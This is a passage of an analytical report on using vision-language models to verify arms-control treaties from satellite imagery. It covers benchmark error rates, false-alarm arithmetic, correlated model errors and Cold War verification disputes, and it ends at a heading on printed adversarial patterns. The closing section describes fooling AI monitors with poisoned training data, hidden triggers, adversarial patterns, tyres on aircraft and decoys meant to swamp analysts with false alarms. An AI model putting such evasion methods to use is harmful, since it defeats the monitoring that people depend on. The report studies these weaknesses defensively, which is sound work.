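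The March study by Liu and colleagues used a stricter measure. Models had to write out their reasoning on 371 questions, and a response counted as containing a hallucination if any statement in its reasoning or answer was unsupported. Three AI models judged each response by majority vote. Depending on the model tested, 47 to 61 percent of responses contained a hallucination, with rates of 47 percent for GPT-4o, 49 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56 percent for Claude 3.7. False claims about objects appeared in 26 to 44 percent of responses and false claims about location in 9 to 16 percent.

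These rates count responses with at least one unsupported statement, so they can be high even when most of what the models wrote was accurate. If each statement has a 5 percent chance of being unsupported and the errors are independent, a response of ten statements has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A model can therefore lower its rate by writing less, which may be why LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model from 2023, had almost the same rate as GPT-4o. The judges were also imperfect. When the other two judges agreed, GPT-5.2 matched them 93 percent of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro only 79 percent.

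### Tests on military images

*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks closer to a military analyst's work. Several of the researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology. They collected 10,738 satellite images of launch sites, training grounds, radar facilities, ports, barracks and airports in 24 countries. GPT-5.4 drafted the questions, most of them multiple choice, and people checked them. The researchers tested 43 VLMs and nine models that outline a described object in an image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five leading VLMs on some of the tasks.

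| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tasks | 71 | 70 | 70 | 64 | 63 |
| Name the broad type of site | 82 | 71 | 81 | 61 | 58 |
| Name the specific type of site | 88 | 64 | 77 | 41 | 70 |
| Count objects | 59 | 56 | 61 | 59 | 37 |
| Draw a box around a described object | 0 | 0 | 15 | 50 | 26 |
| Tell whether a given object is present | 86 | 56 | 66 | 86 | 75 |
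| Say what the site is used for | 67 | 49 | 64 | 40 | 41 |
| Identify a change between images | 87 | 89 | 83 | 94 | 86 |
| Answer when the image is noisy | 72 | 72 | 80 | 54 | 68 |
| Reject objects that are not there | 87 | 96 | 94 | 89 | 87 |

No model scored above 64 percent on counting, the task that would matter most for a treaty that limits bombers or launchers. The models were much better at identifying a change than at identifying a site's purpose, which depends on the kind of inference that misled the analysts at Kumchang-ri.

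The two zeros for drawing boxes are probably not failures of perception. Models write coordinates in different formats, and a score of exactly zero suggests the scoring program expected a different one. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller relative of the model in the table, also scored zero in Lai and colleagues' test, but Fu and colleagues measured 65 percent for it on a similar task.

Lai and colleagues consider rejecting absent objects the models' clearest strength in the robustness tests. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored highest, at 99 percent, but got only 52 percent when asked whether a given object was present. It may answer "no" too readily, which would raise its score on questions about absent objects but make it miss real ones. Retraining against the old bias towards "yes" could cause this, but Lai and colleagues do not break down the errors in enough detail to tell. Fu and colleagues used a harder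 format, in which several options could be correct and choosing any wrong one scored zero, and general-purpose models scored between 15 and 76 percent. A high score on yes-or-no questions about absent objects is therefore weak evidence that a model will not invent objects in an open-ended description of a site.

Another task was to classify facilities as civilian, military or dual-use. Phi-3-Vision, a small and fairly old model, scored 97 percent, while GPT-5.4 scored 30 percent. The images all relate to military scenes, so a model that habitually answers "military" could do well here but raise constant false alarms elsewhere. The test uses only optical images, so it doesn't measure performance on radar images.

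### SAMChat and the case for narrow training

Köksal and Alatan trained a small model, MilChat (called SAMChat in later work), to recognise missile sites. It has about 2 billion parameters, few enough to run on modest hardware near the user.

They took locations from a public list of surface-to-air missile batteries, and an expert confirmed 318 images of 129 sites. For training, they used 101 of those images and 200 civilian ones. The model first learned from written explanations that noted features such as circular launch pads and a radar before drawing a conclusion. It then wrote several descriptions of each image, and the training program rewarded those that used a military word for a military site or avoided such words for a civilian one.

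On the 203 test images of military sites, the original small model used a military word for 19 percent and SAMChat for 81 percent. GPT-4o did so for 32 percent and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 for 13 percent. On 100 civilian images, false alarms rose from one with the original model to two with SAMChat. Köksal and Alatan report SAMChat's result as 98 percent "precision", but the figure is the share of civilian images that the model left unflagged. The gain on military images shows that a little well-chosen training can greatly reduce omissions.

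The evidence is narrow. Köksal and Alatan picked 188 of the 203 military test images because a much larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, had failed to mention anything military in them. That model's score of 7 percent therefore reflects how the images were selected, and the other models would probably do better on a random sample of sites. The civilian images were taken in and around cities, so SAMChat may partly have learned to label remote places as military. A fairer test would include isolated mines, farms and water works. The scoring also checked only for the words "military", "missile" and "silo", so a description that mentioned a missile silo would have counted as correct even if the site had none.

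The same study shows how strongly a prompt's wording affects a model's answers. When Köksal and Alatan asked Qwen2-VL-72B to explain each of the 318 images, its answers mentioned something military for 101. When they asked "Is this a military area?", it answered yes for 245. They did not report results for that question on civilian images, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better recognition and how much from a tendency to answer yes.

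### What is known of the newest models

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. The newest models Lai and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are at least one generation behind current ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) gives a better idea of what current models can do. The Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86 percent. A model with a 97 percent chance of success on each of five independent tries would also get all five right 86 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

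Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with questions about text. That would be expected if the encoder had already discarded the relevant detail, because reasoning cannot recover it. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, which probably makes the scores lower than they would be on a random set of easy questions. But questions that most people find easy are unlikely to involve radar images or rare launchers. Even at 97 percent accuracy, a model would misread about 14 of 450 silos in one pass.

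GPT-6 Astra scored 87 percent on Zhang and colleagues' mapping questions, which is still the most relevant recent result for satellite data, although the questions did not concern weapons. There is little public evidence on how the newest models describe weapons sites.

### Remedies and their measured gains

Most remedies have produced gains of a few percentage points. The table gives results from before and after each change, in percent.

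| Remedy | Model | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Qwen2-VL | Hallucination-free answers | 70.4 | 74.6 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Giving earlier layers more weight | GeoChat | Hallucination-free answers | 40.5 | 43.1 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Retraining on misleading questions | Qwen2-VL | Hallucination-free answers | 70.4 | 77.3 | Zhou and colleagues |
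| Retraining with a hallucination detector | Qwen3.5-9B | Average accuracy on four tests | 68.9 | 72.2 | Liu and colleagues, October |
| Zooming in | GeoZero | Responses with a hallucination | 49.9 | 38.8 | Liu and colleagues, March |

The warning tells the model that the question may mention objects or attributes that are not in the image. It costs almost nothing and achieved about 60 percent of the gain that Zhou and colleagues got from retraining the same model. For the weaker LLaVA-1.5, they combined it with a request to describe the whole scene first, which raised the score from 50.1 to 60.9 percent. (Their abstract calls this an improvement of 21.63 percentage points, but it is a relative gain of that size.)

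#### Retraining

Zhou and colleagues used 30,000 questions for retraining. Half were misleading, and their answers corrected the false premise. Scores improved most on questions about the image itself, from 62 to 90 percent, but did not improve on questions about the type of scene. Another AI model wrote the training answers, and 14 of the 100 checked were wrong, so cleaner data might help more.

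The October study by Liu and colleagues addresses a weakness in ordinary training, which often rewards a correct final answer even if the reasoning mentions things the image does not show. The researchers trained a small detector on about 43,000 diagnosed responses. For each hallucination in a draft, it identifies the type, the cause and what the image actually shows. The model then rewrites the false reasoning, and the answer too if it is wrong. The training rewards drafts that improve.

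Average accuracy rose by 11.6 points for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 5.9 points for one with 4 billion and 3.3 points for one with 9 billion. On one of the four tests, the largest model's accuracy fell from 62.1 to 57.5 percent. If the gains keep shrinking as models grow, the method may do little for frontier models, which are much larger.

Min and colleagues retrained a model on clean and degraded versions of the same questions, so that it learned to prefer answers that hold up under cloud, fog and loose wording. The score of their model, RemoteShield, fell only from 89.5 to 86.7 percent when they degraded its inputs. However, the training and the test simulated cloud in the same way, and real weather or smoke may look different.

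Using a second model to catch hallucinations is risky. Zhou and colleagues trained a small checker to grade answers without seeing the correct ones. It scored all seven models higher than the experts did, giving Qwen2-VL 87 percent when the experts gave it 68.

#### Zooming in

The March method of Liu and colleagues uses a model's own attention weights to decide where to look:

1. The software asks the model where the evidence for the question is, and records the attention weight on each part of the image.
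2. It also asks for a general description of the scene and records those weights.
3. It divides the first set of weights by the second. A large hangar may attract a weight of 0.10 both times, which gives a ratio of 1. A small launcher may attract 0.01 in the general description and 0.04 for the question, which gives a ratio of 4.
4. If the high ratios cluster in one area, the software crops the image to that area, then repeats the process inside the crop with a question about what is there. If they are scattered, it keeps the larger view.
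5. The model answers from the crop together with the full image, on which the software has marked the crop's position.

Hallucinations fell by 11 points in GeoZero, a model built for overhead images, but its average accuracy on three other tests rose only from 45.6 to 47.4 percent. The cropping method seems better at removing unsupported statements than at producing right answers. A simpler cropping method lowered some scores, so it matters where the image is cropped. The method also needs access to the model's attention weights, which companies that sell closed models seldom provide. An analyst can crop by hand instead, but may then select the area that fits an existing suspicion. Cropping also cannot add detail that the satellite did not record.

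#### Coordinates

A developer can require a VLM to give image coordinates for every object it mentions. An analyst can then go straight to the spot and see whether a launcher is there, which is much faster than searching a whole base. None of these studies measures how far such a rule would reduce hallucination. They do measure how accurately models can place a box, usually by dividing the area that the model's box shares with the correct one by the total area that the two boxes cover:

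IoU = shared area / total area covered by both boxes

Testers often require a value above 0.5. Suppose the correct box around a bomber is 40 metres square. If the model's box is the right size but 10 metres too far east, the two boxes share 1,200 of the 2,000 square metres they cover together, and the value is 0.6. At 20 metres too far east, the value is 0.33 and the box fails, although an analyst would still find the aircraft at once. GPT-5.4's 50 percent may therefore understate how useful its coordinates would be. However, coordinates cannot reveal objects that the model fails to report, and a correct box around a tanker truck does not show what the truck is for.

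#### Declining to answer

A model that declines doubtful questions will hallucinate less but leave more work for people. Suppose a model would misread 100 of 1,000 silo images. If it declines 200 images, including 60 that it would have misread, it makes 40 errors in the other 800. Its error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, but analysts now have to read the 200 declined images, 140 of which the model would have read correctly.

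The benefit of declining images depends on how well the model's confidence separates correct readings from wrong ones. If it declined 200 of 1,000 images at random, it would still misread about 80 of the other 800, and the error rate would stay at 10 percent. In a treaty dispute, the model is also likely to decline many of the images that the two sides are arguing about.

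## Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose a model analyzes one image of each of 1,000 military sites every week, or 52,000 images a year, and five of those images show a treaty violation. If the model detects 90 percent of violations and raises a false alarm on 0.5 percent of the other images, more than 98 percent of its alarms will be false, even though it classifies 99.5 percent of all images correctly.

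The numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any rare event:

violations detected = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms = 51,995 × 0.005 ≈ 260

share of alarms that are real = 4.5 / (4.5 + 260) ≈ 1.7 percent

This is Bayes' theorem, which in general form is

P(violation | alarm) = P(alarm | violation) × P(violation) / P(alarm)

P(violation) is the base rate, the share of all readings that involve a violation, which here is about 1 in 10,000. An alarm is strong evidence because it is 180 times as likely when there is a violation as when there is none (0.90/0.005). But it raises the odds of a violation only from 1:10,400 to about 1:58, so a violation is still unlikely.

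If half the images showed a violation, 99.4 percent of the same model's alarms would be right. Developers often test on sets with roughly equal numbers of images with and without violations, and the share of correct alarms in such a test greatly overstates the chance that a particular alarm is right when violations are rare. SAMChat, the small model trained on missile sites, flagged two of 100 civilian images. At that rate it would raise about 1,040 false alarms a year in this example.

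For half of its alarms to be real while it still detected as many violations, the model could raise only one false alarm for about every 11,600 innocent images. To be 95 percent confident that it met this standard, testers would have to show it about 35,000 innocent images and get no false alarms.

The model is still useful because it raises only about five alarms a week, and an analyst can review five images far more easily than 1,000. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) describes such an arrangement, in which software flags changes at nuclear sites and analysts then evaluate them. The false alarms may also come from very few places. Five sites with an odd-looking shed would account for all 260 false alarms in a year if the model flagged each site every week. Analysts could clear each shed once, but they would have to remember that a violation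 could still occur at a cleared site. The serious danger is that somebody treats an alarm as a finding of a violation.

### A second reading

An agency could require two readings to agree before it counts an alarm. If each has the same accuracy and their errors are independent, both will detect 81 percent of violations (0.9²) and both will raise a false alarm on one in 40,000 images without a violation (0.005²). The agency would then get about 4.05 real alarms and 1.3 false ones a year, so 76 percent of alarms would be real. However, it would miss almost one violation a year, compared with one every two years with a single reading.

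A second reading does not help if it shares the first one's error. For example, a second model that mistakes the same shed for a launcher shelter will confirm all 260 false alarms.

Most pairs of readers fall somewhere between these extremes. If two readers have the same error rate p, and the correlation between their errors is r, then

chance that the second repeats an error of the first = p + r(1 − p)

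The table applies this to the example.

| Correlation between errors | Real violations flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 27 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 79 | 5% |
| 0.53 | 4.3 | 138 | 3% |
| 1 (identical) | 4.5 | 260 | 1.7% |

A second reader whose errors are independent of the first reader's clears 199 of every 200 false alarms, but a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors reduces that to about 180.

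The measured correlations between VLMs are mostly much higher than that. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) gave 17 VLMs from eight families the same questions about everyday photographs. The correlation averaged 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between those of different families. Depending on the test, the 17 models carried only as much information as 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones. On 2.5 percent of the questions in one test, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

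*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the errors of three frontier models in pairs. When at least one model in a pair got a question wrong, both got it wrong about a third of the time. In up to 71 to 76 percent of those shared failures, another AI model judged that the two had failed for the same reason. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained vision-language models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, without using the relevant part of the image. Those examples were picked to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how common it is.

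*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), however, found low correlations between models of different architectures. It used college exam questions, where models may differ more in what they know than in how they process a picture. Nobody seems to have published such correlations for weapons sites, and a figure from everyday photographs may not apply to rare false alarms. Still, an agency would need good evidence before assuming a correlation below 0.1.

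Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate models. A plausible reason is that their remaining mistakes are on cases that are hard for all of them.

A person might be a better second reader than another model, because two models may make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to the study. The study did not involve images or report a correlation between people's errors and models' errors. An analyst would also have to read the image before seeing the model's answer, or her errors would no longer be independent of the model's.

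A second sensor can help even if it is fairly poor. Suppose a radar reading detects only 80 percent of violations and raises false alarms on 5 percent of innocent sites, but its errors are independent of the optical reading's. Together the two would flag 3.6 violations and 13 innocent sites a year, so 22 percent of alarms would be real. With a second optical reading that is ten times less prone to false alarms but has a correlation of 0.1 with the first, only 13 percent would be real. A second sensor corrects mistakes about what is at a site, but it does little to correct mistakes about what an object is for, since radar and optical images of a real tanker truck would both show the truck.

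### Missed violations and the choice of threshold

A missed violation leaves no record, so its harm is easy to underestimate. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), a government that wrongly believes a threat has gone will not look for other ways to reduce it, and a state that expects to escape detection has more reason to cheat.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the United States learned only then that there were SS-23s in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. None of these countries was a party to the treaty, so even after the discovery it was unclear whether the Soviet Union had broken it.

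No treaty can rule out every missed violation. In practice, "effective verification" has mostly meant being confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Paul Nitze, who had advised the Reagan administration on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of detecting such violations in time.

An agency can change the balance between missed violations and false alarms by moving the score at which a model raises an alarm. The table gives three invented settings for the model above.

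| Setting | Detection | False-alarm rate | Violations missed a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.02% | 2 | 10 | 22% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 260 | 1.7% |
| Loose | 98% | 5% | 0.1 | 2,600 | 0.2% |

The strict setting misses two violations in five, but a breach large enough to matter usually gives the model many chances to detect it. If a state hides missiles in ten silos, and the model detects each with a probability of 60 percent, the chance that it misses all ten is about 1 in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰). If a single missile stays visible for three weeks, the chance of detecting it at least once is 94 percent. So a government that cares only about significant breaches can accept a strict setting in return for far fewer false alarms. This argument assumes that the misses are independent, and it fails if all ten silos have a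 kind of cover that the model does not recognise.

The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon changes the balance of power much more when the limit is zero.

The right threshold depends on what follows an alarm. If a missed violation costs C_m and a false alarm costs C_f, acting on an alarm is worthwhile when

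P(violation | alarm) > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Asking an analyst to look again takes little effort. If missing a violation is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary second look, a second look is justified whenever the probability of a violation is above 1 percent. The model's 1.7 percent is above that threshold. If a false public accusation is as bad as a missed violation, an accusation is justified only when the probability is above 50 percent. An agency therefore needs at least two thresholds, one for looking again and a much higher one for accusing.

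Engineers can measure the error rates, but they cannot decide how much each kind of error matters. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that neither number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. According to the foreword to Krass's 1985 book on verification, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. An opponent of a treaty could, for example, demand the loose setting and then cite the 2,600 alarms.

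### How governments have settled alarms

Under American-Soviet treaties, each government judged the evidence for itself and took its doubts to a joint commission rather than a court. The first of these commissions, the Standing Consultative Commission, dates from 1972, and its duties included discussing "situations which may be considered ambiguous". It met in private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate that this secrecy made the exchanges more candid (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979).

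The record of those years contains several ambiguous readings of the kind a model might produce. From 1973 the United States put prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres over Minuteman silos while crews worked on them. Soviet officials complained that the shelters looked like deliberate concealment. The Americans replied that they only kept out the weather, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. American analysts, in turn, suspected that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles, which could have been a step towards a banned defence system. Soviet officials denied it, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

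Nobody proved the other side's intent in either case. The commission worked by getting a state to stop the activity that had raised the alarm, which can also reduce future false alarms.

In 1975 analysts dismissed another alarm without the commission. They investigated events that could have been Soviet attempts to blind American satellites, perhaps with lasers, and concluded that several large fires along broken gas pipelines had caused them. The American press reported Soviet violations anyway, and officials had to explain the fires in public.

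Critics thought the commission achieved too little. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that violations had continued, that some were militarily significant, and that it was a mistake to expect satisfactory answers from the commission. The radar case gives this view some support, since the Soviet Union might have stopped because it already had the data it wanted.

Later disputes suggest that a commission can do little unless the accuser can show its evidence. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) compares two such disputes. In one, the United States found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, in the early 1980s. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking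 objects in space, and let three members of Congress visit in 1987. Nobody could dispute where it stood or which way it faced. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it in 1989, when he also wanted progress on other treaties.

The second dispute led to the end of the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. It did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, and did not publicly describe the violation until a year after that. The charge depended on showing that a missile tested over a long range from a fixed launcher was the same as one tested from a mobile launcher. Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence was convincing, but the United States never gave it to Russia or the public. Russia kept denying the charge, and both governments lost much of their interest in saving the treaty, which ended in August 2019.

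A VLM's alarm could lead to a dispute like either of these. Anyone can check a claim that a commercial image shows a radar, but when the alarm comes from a secret model analyzing secret images, the accused state has even less evidence to respond to than Russia did.

### Inspections, and what happens without them

The most direct way to settle an alarm is to inspect the site. The 1991 START treaty allowed inspections of "suspect sites" where banned activity might be occurring. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets any member request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, though no member did so in its first 25 years. North Korea had no such obligation at Kumchang-ri, so American diplomats had to bargain for the visit that revealed empty tunnels.

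False alarms also matter because inspections are scarce. New START allowed each side 18 a year. If an agency used all 18 on alarms chosen at random from the 265 in the example, it would find 0.3 violations on average. Each wasted visit would also make the host less patient. With two independent readings, the agency would have only five or six alarms and could inspect them all.

A field exercise in March 2023 shows the value of having inspectors on site. *Use of Satellite Imagery in Support of On-Site Inspections*, by Shin, Bedenko and Podvig, describes a simulated inspection to confirm that a military site held no nuclear warheads. Once the inspectors named the site, the host was not allowed to move closed vehicles in or out until they arrived, which could take 2 to 12 hours. The plan was to monitor the site by commercial satellite during that time.

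The team approached six companies, and only two could offer suitable times. Clouds prevented the team from getting a sharp optical image before or during the inspection. Two images from a radar satellite, taken at 14:12 and 20:56, showed no important differences. But processing that picks out moving objects suggested that a vehicle might have been on an exit ramp during the ten seconds it took to capture the second image. Shin and colleagues write that this could have counted as a possible violation, depending on the exact terms of the agreement.

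Inspectors at the gate could have stopped the vehicle and looked inside. Without them, the other side would have only a faint radar signal and a denial to go on. A later image could not help, because the vehicle would be gone.

With New START's commission gone, the dialogue the three presidents promised in Shenzhen could eventually become a place to raise such questions. But President Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times.

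### Whose model, and whose threshold

Two governments can each run their own model in private, as they do with their satellites, and have people check the alarms. They don't have to agree on a model to do this, but agreement matters when one government offers the output to the other as evidence. Mayhew and colleagues write that verification has to be feasible, effective and acceptable to all parties, and acceptability is the hardest of these conditions for a VLM to meet.

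When software finds a large, visible object such as a missile silo, the accuser can share the image so that the other side can check it without having to trust the software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that traditional monitoring relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Experts can check an image with a marked position in the same way.

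A claim such as "traffic at this bunker is unusually heavy" depends on what the model learned to treat as normal and on how large a departure somebody chose to flag, so the accused state has good reason to ask about both. If most of the training images came from the accuser's own bases, ordinary activity at the other side's bases might look suspicious. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent for one country and 2 percent for the other, a model would wrongly flag the second country four times as often for the same behaviour. Applying the same threshold to both countries would not make that fair, so the governments would have to agree on error rates measured separately for each.

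Treaty parties might be better off agreeing on something simpler to look for, like the open silo cover in demonstrative verification. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, a multiple-warhead missile essentially identical to an existing single-warhead type. According to Podvig and Woolf, Russia agreed with the United States to mark its launchers distinctively and attach a red box to the missile's container.

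### Transparency and security

Sharing a model would also raise a problem that arms control faced long before AI. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to agreements is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same access can help an enemy attack it.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. The first state can stay closed, in which case the other relies on its own satellites and spies, or it can open up and make detection more likely. Opening up may also improve the other side's prospects in a war. A deal that needs openness must therefore meet two conditions:

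1. The chance of detection is high enough that cheating does not pay.
2. The access reveals so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

Suppose cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection reaches 70 percent. If the host can open up enough to raise that chance to 80 percent before the second condition fails, any level of openness that gives between 70 and 80 percent will support a deal. If the second condition fails at 60 percent, no level of openness will.

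Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspections. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

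Better AI analysis could let satellites detect enough without any new access. On Coe and Vaynman's account, a closed deal then becomes possible without the trade-off. This is probably the strongest argument for using AI in treaty monitoring. Daley argues, however, that better AI analysis also draws more unwanted information from whatever access a state does grant. He is writing about limits on AI development, but the point seems to apply to missiles. A model that could track every mobile launcher well enough to count it would also help an enemy target it. This might especially worry China, which has fewer warheads to lose. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

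In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that complies never triggers a signal that it is cheating. In the 1,000-site example, however, a fully compliant state would trigger about 260 alarms a year, and a state with five violations would trigger about 264. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 16 from year to year. If alarms led to punishment, a state could expect almost as much punishment for complying as for cheating, so the threat would not deter cheating. Analysts have to remove nearly all the false alarms before an alarm can support a treaty in the way the theory requires.

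### Joint tests and shared images

States have tested monitoring methods together before. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out how well their instruments worked. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws on nuclear verification for lessons about agreements on AI and proposes an exchange between experts. It also warns that the main obstacles to verification have been political.

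Two governments could jointly test a model that analyzes images. They would first publish a hash of the model, so that either could detect a later change. Each would supply images of its own sites, with the true contents recorded in a sealed file. Both would then run the same version of the model and compare its answers with the files. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.5 percent, they would need about 600 images without violations and no false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the model misses fewer than 5 percent of violations, they would need about 60 violations and no misses. The governments would have to stage these violations because real ones are so rare.

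Such a test would give both sides the same error rates to argue from, which they lack now. Its main weakness is the choice of images. Governments have little reason to contribute the sites that are hardest to read. A neutral body could reduce this problem by choosing the sites, and it could withhold some images so that developers could not train on them. Secret images would also reveal how good a government's satellites are, but commercial images avoid this.

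Sharing the model is riskier. A government that holds a copy can try different covers and layouts in private until it finds one that the model classifies as innocent, and the published error rates would not apply to that site. Sharing only the test images and results reveals less, but the other side has to trust that the model in use is the one that was tested. A second sensor avoids this choice, because an accuser can show a commercial radar image alongside an optical one without sharing any model. It seems the easiest of the three measures to adopt now, though the 2023 exercise ended with a radar signal that nobody could interpret conclusively from orbit.

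## Camouflage, forged images and attacks on the model

The false alarms in the last section were accidental, but a state with something to hide can also cause errors on purpose. Intelligence officers call this denial and deception, which means hiding real activity from an observer and showing them false activity. The practice is far older than AI, but AI analysis gives a deceiver new options because some changes to an object or image mislead a model but not a human analyst.

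A deceiver can intervene at four points between the ground and the finished report.

| What the deceiver alters | Examples | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Netting, decoys, work timed between satellite passes | Misleads them if done well | Misleads them too, and some patterns may mislead only models |
| The signal | Radar interference | Spoils the image, though trained analysts usually recognise the cause | Spoils the image, and a model may describe the interference as a real object |
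| The image file | Forged damage, tiny changes to pixels | Forgeries mislead many people, tiny changes do not | Both can mislead models |
| The model | Poisoned training data, hidden triggers | None, if people read the image themselves | Misleads the model even when the image is genuine |

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it, often when a person would read it correctly. The alteration can be a printed pattern placed in the scene or a change to the image file.

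### How India hid its 1998 nuclear tests

In late 1995 American analysts saw in satellite images that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, protested to the Indian government and showed it images of the vehicles and equipment that had revealed the test preparations. India suspended the preparations. American intelligence agencies did not predict that India would explode three devices at the same site on 11 May 1998.

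*Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes how crews worked at night, returned heavy equipment to its usual parking spots by dawn, and hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and native plants. Visiting scientists wore military fatigues so that in images they would look like the soldiers who maintained the range. According to Geospatial World, a trade magazine, satellites photographed Pokhran only once every 6 to 24 hours, and Indian scientists knew the schedule. Press reports from the month of the test explained that tyre tracks soon vanish in the desert there and that infrared sensors struggle when the ground reaches 50 degrees Celsius. Some experts quoted in *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) attributed India's success in avoiding detection more to its timing than to American carelessness.

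Clark argues that the 1995 protest taught India exactly which signs the analysts looked for. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, Best (1998) says only that the protest may have revealed something about American capabilities. Many observers also credited the protest with stopping the earlier test, so showing the images had a benefit as well as a drawback.

Accounts differ on whether India also created a diversion. Clark writes that India made preparations for a minor missile test on the east coast look like the launch of a longer-range missile, and that this drew satellites away from Pokhran. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, told reporters he gave that story little credence. He blamed the surprise about equally on American failings and Indian secrecy.

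Software might have helped with one of those failings. Jeremiah said that the agencies collected far more images than they could examine, and only one analyst regularly covered the subject. According to press reports, the first clear signs emerged late on the night before the tests, when the imagery analysts for India were not on alert. A model could have analysed those images at once. Spotting the preparations earlier would have been harder. Jeremiah's team of ten analysts, looking back over five days, could piece together signs that something might be happening, but similar activity had gone on at Pokhran for years. A model trained on images from those years might have classified the preparations as routine. A model trained on the signs from 1995 would have relied on signs that India had learned to hide.

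### Decoys

A decoy gives an observer a false target to find. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden Ukrainian copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Those decoys misled people, or at least a targeting process that people ran.

Russia's use of car tyres on aircraft may mislead mainly machines. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the next year that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. A person looking at the same image still sees a bomber. Moore gave no test figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

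Decoys could also exhaust the analysts who monitor treaties. Jingjie He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggests that patterns designed to trigger a model could in theory create enough false alarms to overwhelm a monitoring system, especially one that tracks moving objects. The earlier example of 1,000 sites, where the model raises about 260 false alarms a year, shows how few decoys this might take. If a state put out 50 decoys and the model flagged each one every week, they would add 2,600 false alarms a year, and the share of alarms that were real would fall from 1.7 to about 0.16 percent. Analysts could check a decoy once and then ignore it if it stayed in place, but if crews moved the decoys around, analysts would have to check every alarm.

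### Printed patterns against aerial detectors

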